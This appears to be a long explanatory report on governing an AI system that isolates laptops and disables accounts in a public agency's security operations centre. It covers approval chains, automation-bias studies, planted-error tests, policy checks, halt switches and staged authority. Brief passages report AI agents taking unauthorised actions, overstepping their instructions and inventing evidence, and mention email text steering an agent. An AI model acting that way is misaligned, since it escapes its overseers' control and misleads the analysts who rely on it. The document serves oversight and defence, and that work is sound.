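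A chain can also lose information. In Hill's example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the result. Everyone does competent work, but the doubts in the original assessment may not reach the executive. Hill calls this "qualification attrition". In the office case, the AI system's first report might have noted that two of the infections were inferred from one weak signal. The shift lead mentions "three probable infections" on the telephone, and the incident commander writes down three infections. Even a short briefing could have included the doubt, which could also have been overlooked in a long one.

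Hill's article is theoretical, but *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from a study of analysts using an AI assistant in a university SOC. On 26 of 108 tickets, the analyst deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report. The analysts may often have resolved the doubt from what they knew about their own network, but nobody reading the report later could tell whether they had.

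An agency that wants several signatures can reduce both problems by having each signer certify something different. For the payment system, the incident commander certifies that an attacker can alter payments, and the director of payments certifies what a shutdown would do to claimants. If the alarm was false, the incident commander has to explain why she believed it. If the shutdown left far more people without money than expected, the director has to explain his estimate. Thompson similarly argued for judging individuals by what each contributed and could have done, rather than placing all the blame on the official at the top or spreading it over the whole group. If nobody can say what a signature certifies, the agency should remove it.

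### When one person signs

A delegation scheme makes it easy to find the person who decided, but the agency may then blame that person for things other people controlled. A shift analyst who wrongly disables a caseworker's account, for example, did not tune the detector, write the conditions in the decision table or choose the AI system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

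According to a survey in SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, 50% of organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable when flawed AI advice causes a security failure. Another 21% decide who is accountable by the severity of the failure, and 18% have no clear owner. SecureWorld argues that analysts who carry the risk need an explicit mandate to override the AI system, and the training and time to do it.

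The agency can protect the analyst by deciding in advance what she is accountable for. She is accountable for checking the conditions in the row, staying within its limits and recording what she did. The official who signed the row is accountable for whether the rule was sensible. If the analyst looked at the evidence the row requires and honestly believed the conditions were met, she should face no discipline if the account turns out to be safe. This protection should not cover an analyst who ignored contrary evidence on her screen or concealed the mistake afterwards.

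The same protection has to cover a decision not to isolate. If only isolation were protected, an analyst worried about her job would isolate every doubtful machine.

In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act generally makes the government the defendant when a federal employee negligently harms someone in the course of her work. The Act does not prevent the agency from disciplining her. It excludes contractors, so a contractor's night analysts need equivalent terms in the contract.

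Protected analysts still have to explain their decisions to a reviewer, which weighs against the objection that they may become careless. They are more likely to be candid if the explanation can't be used to dismiss them. For much the same reason, US aviation authorities have long offered pilots limited protection from penalties when they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

### Whether reviewers catch the AI system's mistakes

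Neither arrangement works well if the people who approve recommendations rarely notice the wrong ones. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that it causes people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most useful experiment with security analysts. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails that staff have reported as suspicious. He recruited 167 professional analysts and gave each 25 real emails to classify. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict on each email, could read a brief explanation, and knew roughly how often the agent was right. A third group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent had set it.

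The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono inserted two false verdicts into each queue. One malicious email was marked "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious", both with plausible explanations.

| What the analyst did | Saw the AI verdict | Worked without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the AI had wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Condemned a harmless email that the AI had wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
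| Cleared a harmless email that the AI had rightly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Condemned a malicious email that the AI had rightly flagged | 88% | 82% |

Analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdicts missed the attack nearly three times as often as those who did not. For the false "malicious" verdicts, the difference between the groups could easily be chance, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp such verdicts. That may be true, but analysts still stopped only 46% of them. If duty managers did no better with isolations, they would approve more than half of the wrongful ones.

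Duty managers may well differ from these analysts. A correct answer on a malicious email earned four times as many points as one on a harmless email, so analysts in doubt had reason to choose "malicious". Pay also depended on speed. The percentages are approximate because each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind.

Bono infers that analysts add little by checking emails the agent has cleared, and that the agent should close those emails itself. Analysts who checked only the emails it flagged would have found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. But the 17% figure also supports showing reviewers the evidence without the verdict. However, analysts without AI wrongly judged 35% of ordinary harmless emails to be malicious. That error rate would be a heavy burden across a whole queue, though it is more acceptable when an analyst rechecks a small sample of closed alerts.

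The field study is more encouraging about how analysts treat AI advice, although it gives no error rate. Banstola and colleagues spent fourteen months in the university SOC, where two of them worked as analysts, and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts the closing report. Six analysts used it on the 108 tickets. They kept some or all of its text on 98 tickets, but kept its verdict on only 72. On 34 tickets they deleted the action it recommended. Once, the assistant named a suspicious web domain that was not in the alert or any search result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the domain came from.

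Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the number of mistakes the analysts accepted is unknown. The SOC's managers gave access only to experienced analysts, who chose which tickets to run through the assistant. These analysts also used an experimental tool at their own risk, and might check less once their managers had officially approved it.

The university analysts used the assistant much more after it began attaching screenshots of the sources it had consulted. This fits the research in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. However, a screenshot confirms only what is on the page. In one case, the alert linked to a database entry on some malware as background, and the assistant reported the malware as though it were on the computer. A genuine screenshot of that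 entry would still have supported the false conclusion.

Smaller studies also give reason for caution. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025), AI advice improved accuracy on routine tasks such as spotting phishing, but people sometimes followed wrong suggestions on harder ones. In a small pilot, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), some participants followed security advice they distrusted. Over-reliance was also a central concern among the 25 SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

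### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic, an AI company, sells a programming agent called Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, and the rate alone does not show that users have stopped reading the requests.

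Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. A duty manager who checks only eight of sixty requests would do about as badly as the testers, catching at most 13% of the mistakes on average.

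The testers were not security analysts, and they worked in a test environment where none of their own systems was at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions in Anthropic's earlier tests. Anthropic cautioned that the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

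The published counts also show that a second reviewer can add little. The automated check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6% of all the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have refused about 16 of the 116. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands were hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. Signers in an approval chain are likewise prone to missing the same dangers when they all read the same summary.

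People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections probably reflect preferences rather than errors, but the finding is still a reason to ask a duty manager to approve one plan for twelve related laptops rather than send her twelve requests.

Review sometimes works. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, an open-source maintainer, whose job is to decide which changes enter a publicly shared program, refused malicious code from an AI agent. One refusal in a test doesn't show how often reviewers succeed. But a maintainer normally reads the proposed code, can ask for an explanation, and must approve the code before it is added. An agency can set up approval of High actions in much the same way.

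In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that having a reviewer makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and avoid blame for them. He would require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before relying on it, and then to submit the proposal to public review.

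Green was mainly concerned with decisions about people, such as bail or benefits, where nobody may ever learn the right answer. A SOC usually learns within hours or days whether an isolated laptop was infected, so it can meet his demand for evidence more easily than a court can. Public review is harder, because publishing a decision table would help attackers, but an auditor or a parliamentary committee could examine the table in private.

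### Measuring an approver with planted errors

An agency can test its approvers by occasionally giving them a recommendation it knows is wrong. Airports do something similar when their X-ray machines add fake images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags.

The SOC manager could take an old false alarm, change the names and dates, and put it in the duty manager's queue with a recommendation to isolate. If she approves it, the software records her answer but isolates nothing. She learns at once that it was a test. Approvers should know that these tests happen, but not when. The explanation attached to the recommendation should be plausible, because an obvious contradiction would only test whether she read it.

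The tests need to include wrong recommendations to do nothing, because Bono's results suggest that people miss these for different reasons than they miss wrong recommendations to act. The agency should also count how often each approver refuses a correct recommendation, because otherwise an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

Small numbers of tests give only a rough answer.

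| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

If six duty managers each receive one planted error a week, the agency will have 100 results in about four months. It could plant more, but people who expect every fifth request to be fake will examine requests more carefully than usual. Planted errors must not start a reporting deadline or reach a service owner, and the SOC should suspend them during a real attack.

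The result replaces the assumed catch rate in the rule for acting before approval. It also helps the agency find the cause of a poor score. If the duty manager's catch rate is 80% on quiet nights and 20% on busy ones, the agency should shorten her queue. If the rate is low even when she has enough time and training, her approval provides little protection, and the agency needs a different approver or a milder action.

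Planted errors can also test improvements to the approval process. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it. Before an office is isolated, the duty manager could read the evidence and enter her own decision before the software shows its recommendation. This adds a few minutes, which is too long a delay for isolating an ordinary laptop. The agency could use this step for half the planted errors and compare the catch rates with and without it.

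### What the decision record must hold

A manager who has to explain an isolation six months later will remember little about it. An auditor cannot rely on running the AI system again, because the same prompt can produce a different action, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. They also warn that when several agents work together, scattered logs can hide which one caused an error. The agency therefore has to save the system's output in one place at the time it is produced.

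This example records the wrongful isolation of an executive's laptop.

| Field | What to keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | What the approver saw, and which sources the AI system searched | Password-theft alert; login to a file server; no search of the approved software list |
| Recommendation | The exact text, with any doubts | Isolate; program not identified |
| Model version | The model, its instructions and its settings | Version 4.2, instructions dated 3 March |
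| Rule relied on | The row and version of the decision table | Executive's laptop, version 11 |
| Person | Name and role; for an automatic action, the official who signed the row | The duty manager's name |
| Reasons | The person's own words, including for a refusal | "File-server login at an unusual hour" |
| Time | When the recommendation arrived, and when she opened it, decided and the software acted | 2.10, 2.14, 2.19 and 2.20 a.m. |
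| Reversal | Who reversed it, when and why | Duty manager, 3.05 a.m.; the program was an approved backup tool |

The auditor can see that the duty manager spent five minutes on the evidence and that nobody had searched the list of approved software. The agency can then add that search to the conditions for the row.

Whoever approves an action has to give their own reasons. In the university SOC, analysts filed the assistant's text word for word on 35 tickets. That is efficient for a routine report, but if a duty manager pastes the recommendation into the reasons field, the auditor learns only what the AI system produced. The software should keep the recommendation separate from the manager's reasons and mark any text she copied.

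The record should include decisions to do nothing, calls that nobody answered and vetoes that expired, since an investigation into a missed attack will depend on them.

Fatouros and colleagues include most of these fields in their design for regulated SOCs. Nobody can edit its log, and a correction becomes a new entry that refers to the old one. To limit exposure, the design stores references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where it can. That is sensible, but if the agency deletes its server logs after 90 days, the evidence behind a reference will be gone, so the agency must keep the evidence for as long as the record. The AI agents should have no permission to write to the log, a precaution that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend.

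Fatouros and colleagues aim to let someone diagnose a failed workflow within five minutes, though they have not yet tested this. Any agency could run a simple check each quarter by giving a few records to somebody who was not on shift and asking them to explain what happened.

### Who answers for which mistake

In their guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask organisations to clearly assign responsibility for the system's errors and to define legal accountability in their policies.

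| Mistake | Officer on shift | Agency | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful isolation | Whether she checked the conditions, and how quickly she released the system once she knew | The official who signed the row: whether the conditions and limits were sensible | Whether the tool exceeded its permissions or raised far more false alarms than the vendor had stated |
| Failure to isolate | Whether she acted on the evidence she saw or escalated it | The CISO: staffing, on-call cover and defaults; the service owner: any veto he used | Whether the tool failed to detect what the contract promised |
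| Wrongly closed alert | Alerts that she closed or reviewed herself | The official who allowed automatic closure: which alerts it covered and how many analysts rechecked | Whether it hid a known blind spot or changed the model without notice |

When the AI system isolates a healthy laptop on its own, within its limits, no officer on shift made the decision. The CISO is accountable for the isolation because she signed the row authorising it, while the shift analyst is accountable only for what she did after seeing it.

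The agency remains answerable to the public in every case. A claimant who does not receive a payment has no contract with the vendor and should not have to find out whose software was at fault. The agency can recover money from the vendor afterwards if the contract allows it.

Software contracts usually limit what the vendor owes, often to a sum related to the fees. After the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, Delta Air Lines sued the company for losses that it put at more than $500 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, while CrowdStrike maintained that the contract limited what it owed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software sold after 9 December 2026 as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury or damaged property, so an agency could not use it to recover the cost of losing its claims service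 for a day.

The agency therefore has to negotiate terms before it buys. The contract should require the vendor to state its error rates and how it measured them, give notice before changing the model, hand over logs, and help investigate mistakes. It should also say who pays to restore systems if the tool acts outside its permissions. The vendor cannot fairly be held responsible for a threshold the agency chose, or for an approver to whom the agency gave sixty requests in two hours. If the vendor's analysts also run the SOC at night, the vendor is responsible for their conduct within the authority the contract gives them.

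### The two arrangements compared

| Test | Approval chain | Delegation scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A named person with authority | Several names, which help only if each signature certifies something different | One name for each decision, and the official who signed the row |
| The necessary information | Doubts can disappear each time one person briefs the next | The authoriser can look at the evidence directly; for an automatic action, the official judged only the rule |
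| A real chance to refuse | Any signer can refuse, but may assume that somebody else has checked | Good if the queue is short; for an automatic action, only the official who signed the row could refuse, in advance |
| An explanation to someone entitled to ask | Each signer can point to the others | Easy to obtain, but the blame may fall on a junior officer |
| Catching the AI system's mistakes | Extra signers add little if they all read the same summary | Depends heavily on one person, whose catch rate the agency should measure |
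| A record that an auditor can follow | Needs the evidence and reasons for every signer | Needs one set of reasons, and the signed row |
| Most useful safeguard | A separate question for each signer | Protection for officers who act in good faith within the table |

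## Enforcing, testing and withdrawing the AI system's authority

The agency has to build the AI system's limits into software, because approving them in the decision table does not enforce them. The CISO may sign a row that lets the system isolate five laptops an hour, but if the system's account can isolate any machine on the network, it could still isolate fifty, and one wrong conclusion could take the claims service offline. Human approvers miss too many wrong recommendations to be the only safeguard.

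### From a signed row to a software limit

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on autonomous AI agents, after several incidents in which such systems took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards inside a model, because these may fail or be bypassed.

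Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, with only the permissions its task requires and credentials that last as short a time as possible. At the benefits agency, the AI system should therefore not use an analyst's account. If it did, the log would record its isolations under her name, and nobody could lock it out without locking her out too.

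Permissions alone are usually too coarse to reproduce a row. A security product may offer a single permission to isolate devices, which covers payment servers as well as laptops and has no hourly limit. The agency therefore needs a policy check, a small piece of ordinary software between the AI system and the security tools. The AI system can only send requests, because the policy check holds the credentials needed to carry them out.

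Suppose the AI system asks to isolate the caseworker's laptop at 2.10 a.m.

| Question | Where the policy check looks | What makes it refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Is the row in force? | The signed table, with its expiry date and approved model version | An expired row or an unapproved model |
| Does the row cover this machine? | The equipment register | Anything except a staff laptop |
| Is the machine off limits? | The never-touch list | Any match |
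| Does the evidence exist? | The security software's own alerts | No password-theft or malware alert for this laptop |
| Is there room under the cap? | The number of isolations in the past 60 minutes | Five already |

If the request passes, the policy check sends the command and starts the four-hour timer. If it fails, the shift analyst receives it as a recommendation. The request also fails if the software cannot check a condition, for example because the equipment register is offline.

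The policy check depends on accurate records. If the register lists the laptop that sends the payment file as an ordinary staff laptop, the request will pass the check. As with the table, the AI system's account must not have permission to edit the register or the list, or the system could extend its own authority by relabelling a server.

The never-touch list names systems that the AI system may never isolate or disable, although people still may. The benefits agency would list its payment servers, the identity service, the panic buttons, two emergency administrator accounts and the SOC's own consoles. An unsigned blog post, trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, sensibly recommends that the business, not the SOC, decide which machines can't tolerate even a brief mistake. An attacker on a listed system is safe from automatic containment, so the list should be short and any alert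 about a listed system should go straight to a person.

### Why the cap matters

An attacker who can provoke false alarms can use isolation to cause an outage. daily.dev summarises a SANS Institute paper in which a researcher caused Microsoft's automatic defences to disable every account in a directory, including the administrators' accounts.

If the AI system can fully isolate up to five laptops an hour on its own authority, for up to four hours each, it can keep at most 20 isolated at once. That is 1% of the laptops if each of the 2,000 staff has one. The cap should apply to any 60-minute period, because if the count restarted on the hour, the system could isolate five laptops at 2.59 and five more at 3.00. All the agency's automated tools should also share one count, because two tools with separate caps could isolate ten laptops an hour.

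The cap also slows the response to a real outbreak. If ransomware reaches 40 laptops, 35 of them have to wait for an analyst, and an attacker might use decoys to reach the cap before the real attack. When the AI system reaches the cap, the software should alert the duty manager at once, and the analyst should be able to approve isolating a group of related laptops in one step.

### Expiry and the halt switch

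Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. The decision table's expiry date, perhaps six months after the signature, similarly limits how long the agency can rely on a forgotten decision. If nobody renews a row by then, the policy check sends all requests under that row to an analyst, which is somewhat slower.

Someone must also be able to stop the AI system at any moment. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may require cutting the agent's network access and its link to the underlying model as well as stopping the program. At the benefits agency, the analyst first sets the policy check to refuse everything, which takes seconds. She or a colleague then revokes the credentials and closes the connections.

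Commands that the AI system has already sent may still take effect after it is halted. According to trackr.live, which relays Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft's security software keeps trying for up to three days to isolate a laptop that is offline. A caseworker could open her laptop on Wednesday and lose her connection because of a mistaken command sent on Monday night. Whoever halts the system therefore has to cancel pending commands and check each existing isolation, because releasing every laptop automatically would also release the infected ones.

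The shift analyst should be able to halt the system without asking anyone. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company that builds such agents, argues in a comment to Professional Security that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". If the analyst works for a contractor, her contract will need to give her this permission. The off switch must also work when the identity service is down.

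*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The paper mostly discusses companies that build advanced AI, but it puts the same questions to organisations that use it. It calls for a named person, a date, a measurable number and a stop tested under independent observation. The agency could meet this standard by recording who last halted the system, when, and how many seconds passed before the policy check refused a request.

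### Authority that comes with the product

An agency can delegate authority to software without noticing. Microsoft Defender, a widely used set of security tools, has a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from laptops, login systems, email and cloud services to identify the machines and accounts an attacker controls, and cuts them off during the attack. Microsoft says the feature is built in, unlike platforms on which customers create their own automatic responses. Appel, who writes about configuring Microsoft's security tools, explains that it is on by default once the agency has met the feature's technical prerequisites.

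If the benefits agency used Defender with these defaults, several rows of its table would be wrong.

| Action | What the agency's table requires | What attack disruption may do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a staff laptop | At most five an hour by software | Contain or isolate it; the settings Microsoft describes include no hourly cap |
| Isolate an executive's laptop | Duty manager's approval | Treat it like any other workstation |
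| Disable a caseworker's account | Shift analyst's approval | Disable it automatically |
| Disable a privileged account | Duty manager's approval | Disable it automatically |

The settings are easy to misread. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes the level "Semi - require approval for all folders" as requiring approval for all remediation, but Microsoft's configuration instructions state that this level lets attack disruption act without manual approval. The approvals may apply only to cleaning up files after an investigation. An official who chose this level could reasonably believe that every action required prior approval, so the agency should ask Microsoft in writing which actions will wait for approval.

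By default, the feature uses the LocalSystem account of a domain controller, a server that checks staff logins, to disable accounts held on the agency's own servers. LocalSystem can do far more than disable a caseworker's account. The agency can choose a different account for these actions, and should check that it has enough permission to do them and little else.

Microsoft claims at least 99% confidence for containment actions, based on the precision of its detectors in real use. If precision means the share of detections that are right, at most one in a hundred would be wrong. That would be far better than the detector in the earlier example, whose alerts were right 9% of the time. However, the figure is Microsoft's own and does not describe any one agency's network. According to trackr.live, Microsoft has also published no false-positive rates for the wider deployment.

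*Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, from iTnews, reports that the new isolation action, still in preview, applies only to workstations and lifts automatically after a set period. An infected laptop could then regain full access, whereas under the benefits agency's table a laptop that nobody has reviewed regains only email. The shift analyst therefore needs a reminder before the period ends.

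Customers can exclude accounts, groups of devices and network addresses, although Microsoft discourages this because it weakens protection. Excluding a group of devices also affects automatic investigation on those devices. To switch the whole feature off, an agency has to open a support case and explain why.

Switching it off would probably be a mistake for most agencies, given how fast some attackers move. The benefits agency could leave it on for staff laptops and sign a row that describes what it does. The agency could exclude executives' laptops and the two emergency administrator accounts. Excluding every privileged account would remove automatic protection from the accounts attackers want most, so the CISO may prefer to change that row to match the product.

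An agency can find out what its tools already do by comparing three months of automatic actions with its table. Microsoft Defender lists these actions in its Action center and tags the incidents "Attack Disruption". The agency should also look for other automation that interferes with these actions. For example, Microsoft warns that a script that regularly re-enables current employees' accounts could restore one that attack disruption has just disabled.

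### Three designs and the evidence for them

The query broker of De La Cruz and colleagues checks an AI system's searches against policy before they run. The AI system drafts a plan and picks an approved query template. The broker then checks the user's permissions, the data source, the time range and the number of rows the query could return, and approves, changes, rejects or escalates the query. Only a read-only connection can run it. At a benefits agency, this could stop an AI system from pulling every claimant's email records to investigate one laptop.

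De La Cruz and colleagues propose strict tests before a pilot, including one in which the broker must block every deliberately unsafe request in a test set. The broker is still unproven in production, and it excludes device isolation and account disabling because these need separate governance. An agency can borrow the structure for isolation, but wrongly blocking an isolation may let an attacker reach the file server, whereas wrongly blocking a search delays the analyst by a few minutes.

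AgentSOC goes further by proposing a response to an alert. In Roy and Singh's design, a language model suggests explanations for the alert, and the system tests each against a map of the network and its users' privileges. It sends high-impact responses to an analyst and can carry out the rest itself. The proof of concept ran in dry-run mode and isolated nothing, so the fast result reported earlier provides no evidence about wrongful isolations.

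Its worked example also shows how such a check can mislead. A finance worker's account made an unusual login request, and the model proposed two kinds of attack and one innocent explanation, a misconfiguration. The system rejected the innocent explanation because its map held no service or task linked to that user. The account had been stolen in this example, but many agencies have incomplete records, and a system that treats a missing record as evidence against an innocent explanation will wrongly isolate more machines.

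Google's design relies mostly on software to contain both people and AI agents. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system that checks each attempt to use a piece of data and allows it, denies it or issues a challenge. The user may have to touch a security key, explain the request or get a manager's approval. Fixed rules set a minimum standard, and AI reasoning adds restrictions when behaviour looks unusual. If the risk seems greater, the system contains the person by removing some or all of their access.

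Valente and Zalewski envision software making the vast majority of containment decisions and sending only a tiny percentage to human review. Some containments would end when the user passes a challenge. For others, the security team might interview the user and her manager before restoring access. This is a vision with no published error rates, so an agency can't use it as evidence that automatic containment is safe.

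The challenge is still a useful idea for the benefits agency. Before disabling a caseworker's account, the AI system could require her to touch her security key, which would take her a few seconds if the alarm were false. Containment that only an interview can lift would be much harsher, because if the security team works office hours, a wrong decision on Friday evening could lock her out until Monday.

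### Four stages for each action

An AI system should earn authority for each type of action separately, because a good record of isolating laptops is little evidence that it can safely disable accounts.

| Stage | What the AI system does | What the SOC learns |
|---|---|---|
| Logged recommendations | Records what it would have done, while analysts work without seeing it | How often it is wrong |
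| Prior approval | Proposes the action and waits | How long approval takes, and how often people catch errors |
| Supervised action | Acts while an analyst watches each case and can reverse it | How quickly staff can undo a mistake |
| Standing authority | Acts within the row's limits, with review afterwards | Whether the record holds up over time |

In the first stage, the SOC hides the AI system's recommendations from analysts so that they don't influence the decisions used for comparison. The signed row must exist by the third stage, because the AI system then acts without asking for approval. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. The benefits agency could therefore start supervised action on weekday mornings, when a caseworker whose laptop is isolated can walk over to the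 IT desk.

Most actions do not need to reach the fourth stage. Logging can reach it quickly, while disabling a privileged account may reasonably require prior approval for years.

### Three hundred cases without a mistake

The SOC needs a test for deciding when an action may move up a stage. If the AI system is wrong in a share *p* of its isolations, and the cases are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* cases is:

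(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a true error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct cases in a row is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If the SOC finds no mistakes in 300 comparable cases, it can say with 95% confidence that the system's error rate is below about 1%, because a system that is wrong 1% of the time or more would get all 300 right less than 5% of the time.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no mistakes |
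|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An agency that wants to allow for one error can plan a longer test. One error in 473 cases gives the same assurance as none in 299. The agency has to choose the number of cases beforehand, because if it restarts the count after every error, even a poor system will eventually pass by luck.

The rule for acting before approval would allow many more than one in a hundred laptop isolations to be wrong. But that calculation assumed that the agency knew how often its alerts were right and that mistakes happened one at a time, so a stricter test is reasonable before an agency first grants standing authority. An agency that considers this test excessive could use 59 cases instead.

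Collecting 300 cases takes twelve weeks if the system recommends 25 laptop isolations a week, but more than twelve years if it recommends isolating an office's network segment twice a month. The test therefore can't justify automating rare actions, and exercises are only a partial substitute.

The cases must also be comparable and separate. They should involve the same action on the same kind of machine, with the same model and settings, and include nights as well as days. Ten laptops infected by one email are closer to one case than ten. If the 300 laptops came from only 30 such incidents, the evidence might rule out error rates of about 10% or more, but not lower ones.

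Reviewers' mistakes weaken the result further. If reviewers notice only half of the wrongful isolations, a clean record over 300 isolations supports an error rate below about 2%. The test also does not cover infected laptops that the AI system left alone, which the SOC has to find by sampling.

### After a new model or a change to the network

The 300 cases come from one AI system on one network. A new model version may interpret the same alert differently, even if the vendor reports that it is better on average. The network can also change. Suppose the IT department installs a new password manager on all 2,000 laptops. The password manager reads stored passwords, much as the attacker's program did, and the AI system starts isolating healthy machines. The system's record then no longer predicts its error rate, even though the model is the same.

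The policy check can refuse any model version that the row doesn't name. The action then returns to prior approval while the SOC tests the new version. As a quick first test, the SOC can run it on saved evidence from the earlier cases and examine every disagreement. The old version flagged all of those cases, so the test also needs a sample of laptops that it left alone, to find healthy machines that only the new version would isolate. After that, the SOC might require 59 clean live cases before restoring authority, and the full 300 after a major change.

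Approval is harder when the AI is built into a vendor's product. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before release and then keeps adjusting them, so there may be no single version to approve. An agency that uses such a product should keep checking the product's most recent isolations instead of relying on an old test. The IT department should also tell the SOC before it changes the network, for example by installing software on every laptop.

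### Taking authority back

The agency should decide in advance what would justify withdrawing the system's authority, because an official who has praised the system to ministers may be slow to admit a problem.

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The AI system tries to carry out an action that no row allows | Halt it, even if the policy check blocked the action |
| Text in an email or log appears to have directed its behaviour | Halt it |
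| The policy check or the decision log stops working | Halt it |
| Two wrongful laptop isolations occur in a week | Return laptops to prior approval |
| The vendor changes the model or its instructions without notice | Return every action to prior approval |
| Nobody on shift can release a healthy laptop within an hour | Require prior approval during those hours |

De La Cruz and colleagues also recommend revoking an agent's access to its tools after it attempts a prohibited action. Even if the attempt is blocked and does no harm, it shows that the system is not behaving as its designers intended.

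The fourth trigger allows for chance errors. With 25 isolations a week and a true error rate of 1%, two or more mistakes will occur in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. An agency that withdrew authority after every mistake would do so about once a month.

An attacker might also provoke two false alarms to get the automatic response withdrawn. The action therefore returns to requiring prior approval instead of stopping altogether, so an analyst still receives the recommendations. Software can withdraw authority automatically, but restoring it requires a signature, like any other extension of the authority in the table.

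### An out-of-hours drill

The agency can test all of this in about an hour, using a spare laptop and a harmless test file that security software treats as malware. Staff should know that drills take place, but not when. The CISO should know the date and cancel the drill if a real attack is under way.

At 3 a.m. the organiser triggers the alert and times how long the AI system takes to isolate the laptop and how long the analyst takes to release it. The organiser then submits a sixth isolation request within the hour, and another for a dummy machine on the never-touch list. The policy check should refuse both. Next, the analyst halts the AI system, and the organiser measures the time until the system can no longer act. Finally, the analyst rings the duty manager and the incident commander on the numbers in the table.

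One test should use a laptop connected from home. According to trackr.live, some machines that send all their traffic through a virtual private network can't reach Microsoft's security service once isolated. If the release command can't reach the laptop, the action should not be graded Low for reversibility.

The organiser should record the times and failures and repeat any failed step within a few weeks. A drill every three months would probably be enough, with an extra one after the SOC changes its contractor or its AI system.

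### When the AI system is down

Analysts can mistake a failed AI system for a night without incidents. To detect a failure, ordinary software can send the AI system a test alert every fifteen minutes and warn the shift analyst if it doesn't respond.

The analyst takes over laptop isolations under the existing table, but she cannot also review every alert the AI system would have closed. The system closes 10,000 alerts a week, or about 60 an hour. Two analysts who spend six minutes on each alert can review 20 an hour, so two-thirds will wait. The SOC needs a written order of priority, perhaps starting with alerts about privileged accounts, the payment system and password theft. It can also keep a simple rule that isolates laptops with known malware, under the same cap.

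Analysts who always work with the AI system will become slow at working without it, so the SOC might switch it off for one quiet shift a month. After an outage, the system should not work through the backlog of alerts on its own authority. A laptop that looked infected five hours ago may have since been repaired, so an analyst should approve any isolation based on an alert more than half an hour old.

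### A small council with a shared centre

A council with 300 staff and two IT technicians cannot run its own SOC. It may share one with its neighbours, but it still has decisions to make. ICAEW, an accountancy body, notes that the NCSC's August advice covers small organisations and the public sector. The council may already have delegated some authority, because Microsoft's edition for smaller businesses likewise starts containing devices and user accounts as soon as it detects certain attacks.

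Such a council could manage with four rows. The centre's AI system may isolate up to two staff laptops an hour, which limits it to eight at once, affecting under 3% of staff. The centre's analysts may disable staff accounts. Only the council's on-call officer, or a named alternate, may take a server or a public service offline. Anything else follows the centre's emergency rule, which the council should read before signing. A never-touch list of about ten entries would cover systems such as payroll, the telephones and the alarms that older residents use to call for help.

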